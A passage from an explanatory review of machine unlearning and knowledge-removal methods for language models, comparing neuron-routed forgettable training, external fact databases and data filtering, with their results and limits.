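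| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 26 | 31 |
| FEVER (checking a claim against evidence) | 86 | 95 |
| HaluBench (spotting unsupported answers) | 70 | 80 |

These tasks count as reasoning by Wang and colleagues' definition. Some of the gains may come from the placeholders, which mark every name in the passage and show whether it is a person or a place. Even if the placeholders explain all of the gain, a model that lacked nearly all facts about named people and places could still read and judge evidence. Cohen and colleagues also report that the model kept its general language ability. However, the models are small and had extra training on each task before the test.

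The other experiment kept the facts in the training data but made each source removable. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with one billion weights on Wikipedia, treating each of its roughly six million articles as a separate source. Each MLP layer has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. The article's title determines which 100 of the pool are switched on while the model trains on that article. Facts found in only one article tend to be stored in its 100 neurons, because the shared neurons also receive conflicting updates from every other article. Facts that many articles repeat are stored in the shared neurons.

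To forget an article, the developer stops using the 100 neurons assigned to it, and the model uses those of the most similar remaining article instead. Ghosal and colleagues compared the result with a model retrained without the article. Both models lacked the facts they could have learned only from that article, but had the facts that appeared elsewhere or that they could infer. Gradient ascent and NPO, applied to the same articles, damaged these shared facts about as fast as the facts specific to the article. Since the articles were the same, the extra loss came from the method.

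This kind of forgetting leaves the facts in the weights. To erase them, a developer can set the article's neurons to zero, but other articles share those neurons. If the masks are independent, erasing one article removes 1/80 of the pool, and erasing 55 removes about half. Tens of thousands of erasures would remove the whole pool, along with nearly everything the model knows from single articles.

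### Keeping facts in a database

A model can also be trained not to store facts in the first place. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a language model to extract 54.6 million facts, as triplets, from three billion tokens of Wikipedia. They put the facts in a database and inserted a lookup into the text wherever a fact occurred. For the sentence "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio", for example, the model is trained to write the query for his birthplace, but the loss excludes the answer that the database returns. Training therefore does little to make the model memorise "Ajaccio".

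The models trained without the facts, which had 124 to 382 million weights, predicted ordinary text better than otherwise identical models that had to memorise everything, with perplexity about two points lower on average. Both kinds scored about the same on five tests of language understanding. The largest model completed 58.1 percent of factual statements correctly with the database on and 38.5 percent with it off, compared with 52.0 percent for its memorising counterpart. Some of the facts were evidently still stored in the weights, or were easy to guess.

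Forgetting then means deleting rows. On TOFU, with 5 percent of the authors to forget, deletion passed the test of similarity to the retrained model and did not reduce utility, while NPO did. *Co-LMLM* (2026), a later version of the design, gives the same result. Deleting even 27,000 rows would not change the weights, so the mechanisms behind the collapse of GPT-2 XL would not apply.

Some deleted facts can still be recovered. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) found that the weights almost never supplied a deleted answer, but the database sometimes did, through other entries or near matches. Between 0.7 and 13.6 percent of deleted facts survived, depending on the database. Zhao and colleagues also describe complex reasoning as an open challenge for their design. Letting a model search may bring larger gains. In *Search From the Start* (2026),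 a model with 400 million weights that learned to search during pretraining answered questions better on average than a model with three billion weights and no search.

### Limits of the comparison

These methods don't help with an existing model, because developers must choose the filter, the modules or the database before training. Requests to delete personal data arrive afterwards, and developers can't predict whose address someone will want removed next year. Retraining for each request would take a lot of compute, since training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 15,600 GPU-hours.

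The comparison may also underestimate what filtered models know. In *DETER*, a filtered model with about a billion weights caught up with an unfiltered one on medical articles after further training on 100,000 tokens, about the length of one book. One book cannot teach much medicine, so either the filter had missed a lot or the measure mostly reflects the style of medical articles. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 305 million tokens of training on hazardous biology, but their test was based on answers to questions, which are harder to improve by learning a style.

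The tests of reasoning are also limited. Most of those used on the filtered models are multiple-choice or require only a short answer, whereas unlearning damaged the reasoning models most when they had to write long solutions.

Damage from the removal procedure may also not account for all of a filtered model's advantage. A model trained with certain facts may have come to rely on them for its skills, as Merullo and colleagues suspect of memorised sums in arithmetic, whereas a model trained without them could have learned those skills another way. Removing the sums could then damage the first model's arithmetic however carefully a developer did it, even though the second might calculate well. That kind of dependence is unlikely for facts such as where a governor lived.
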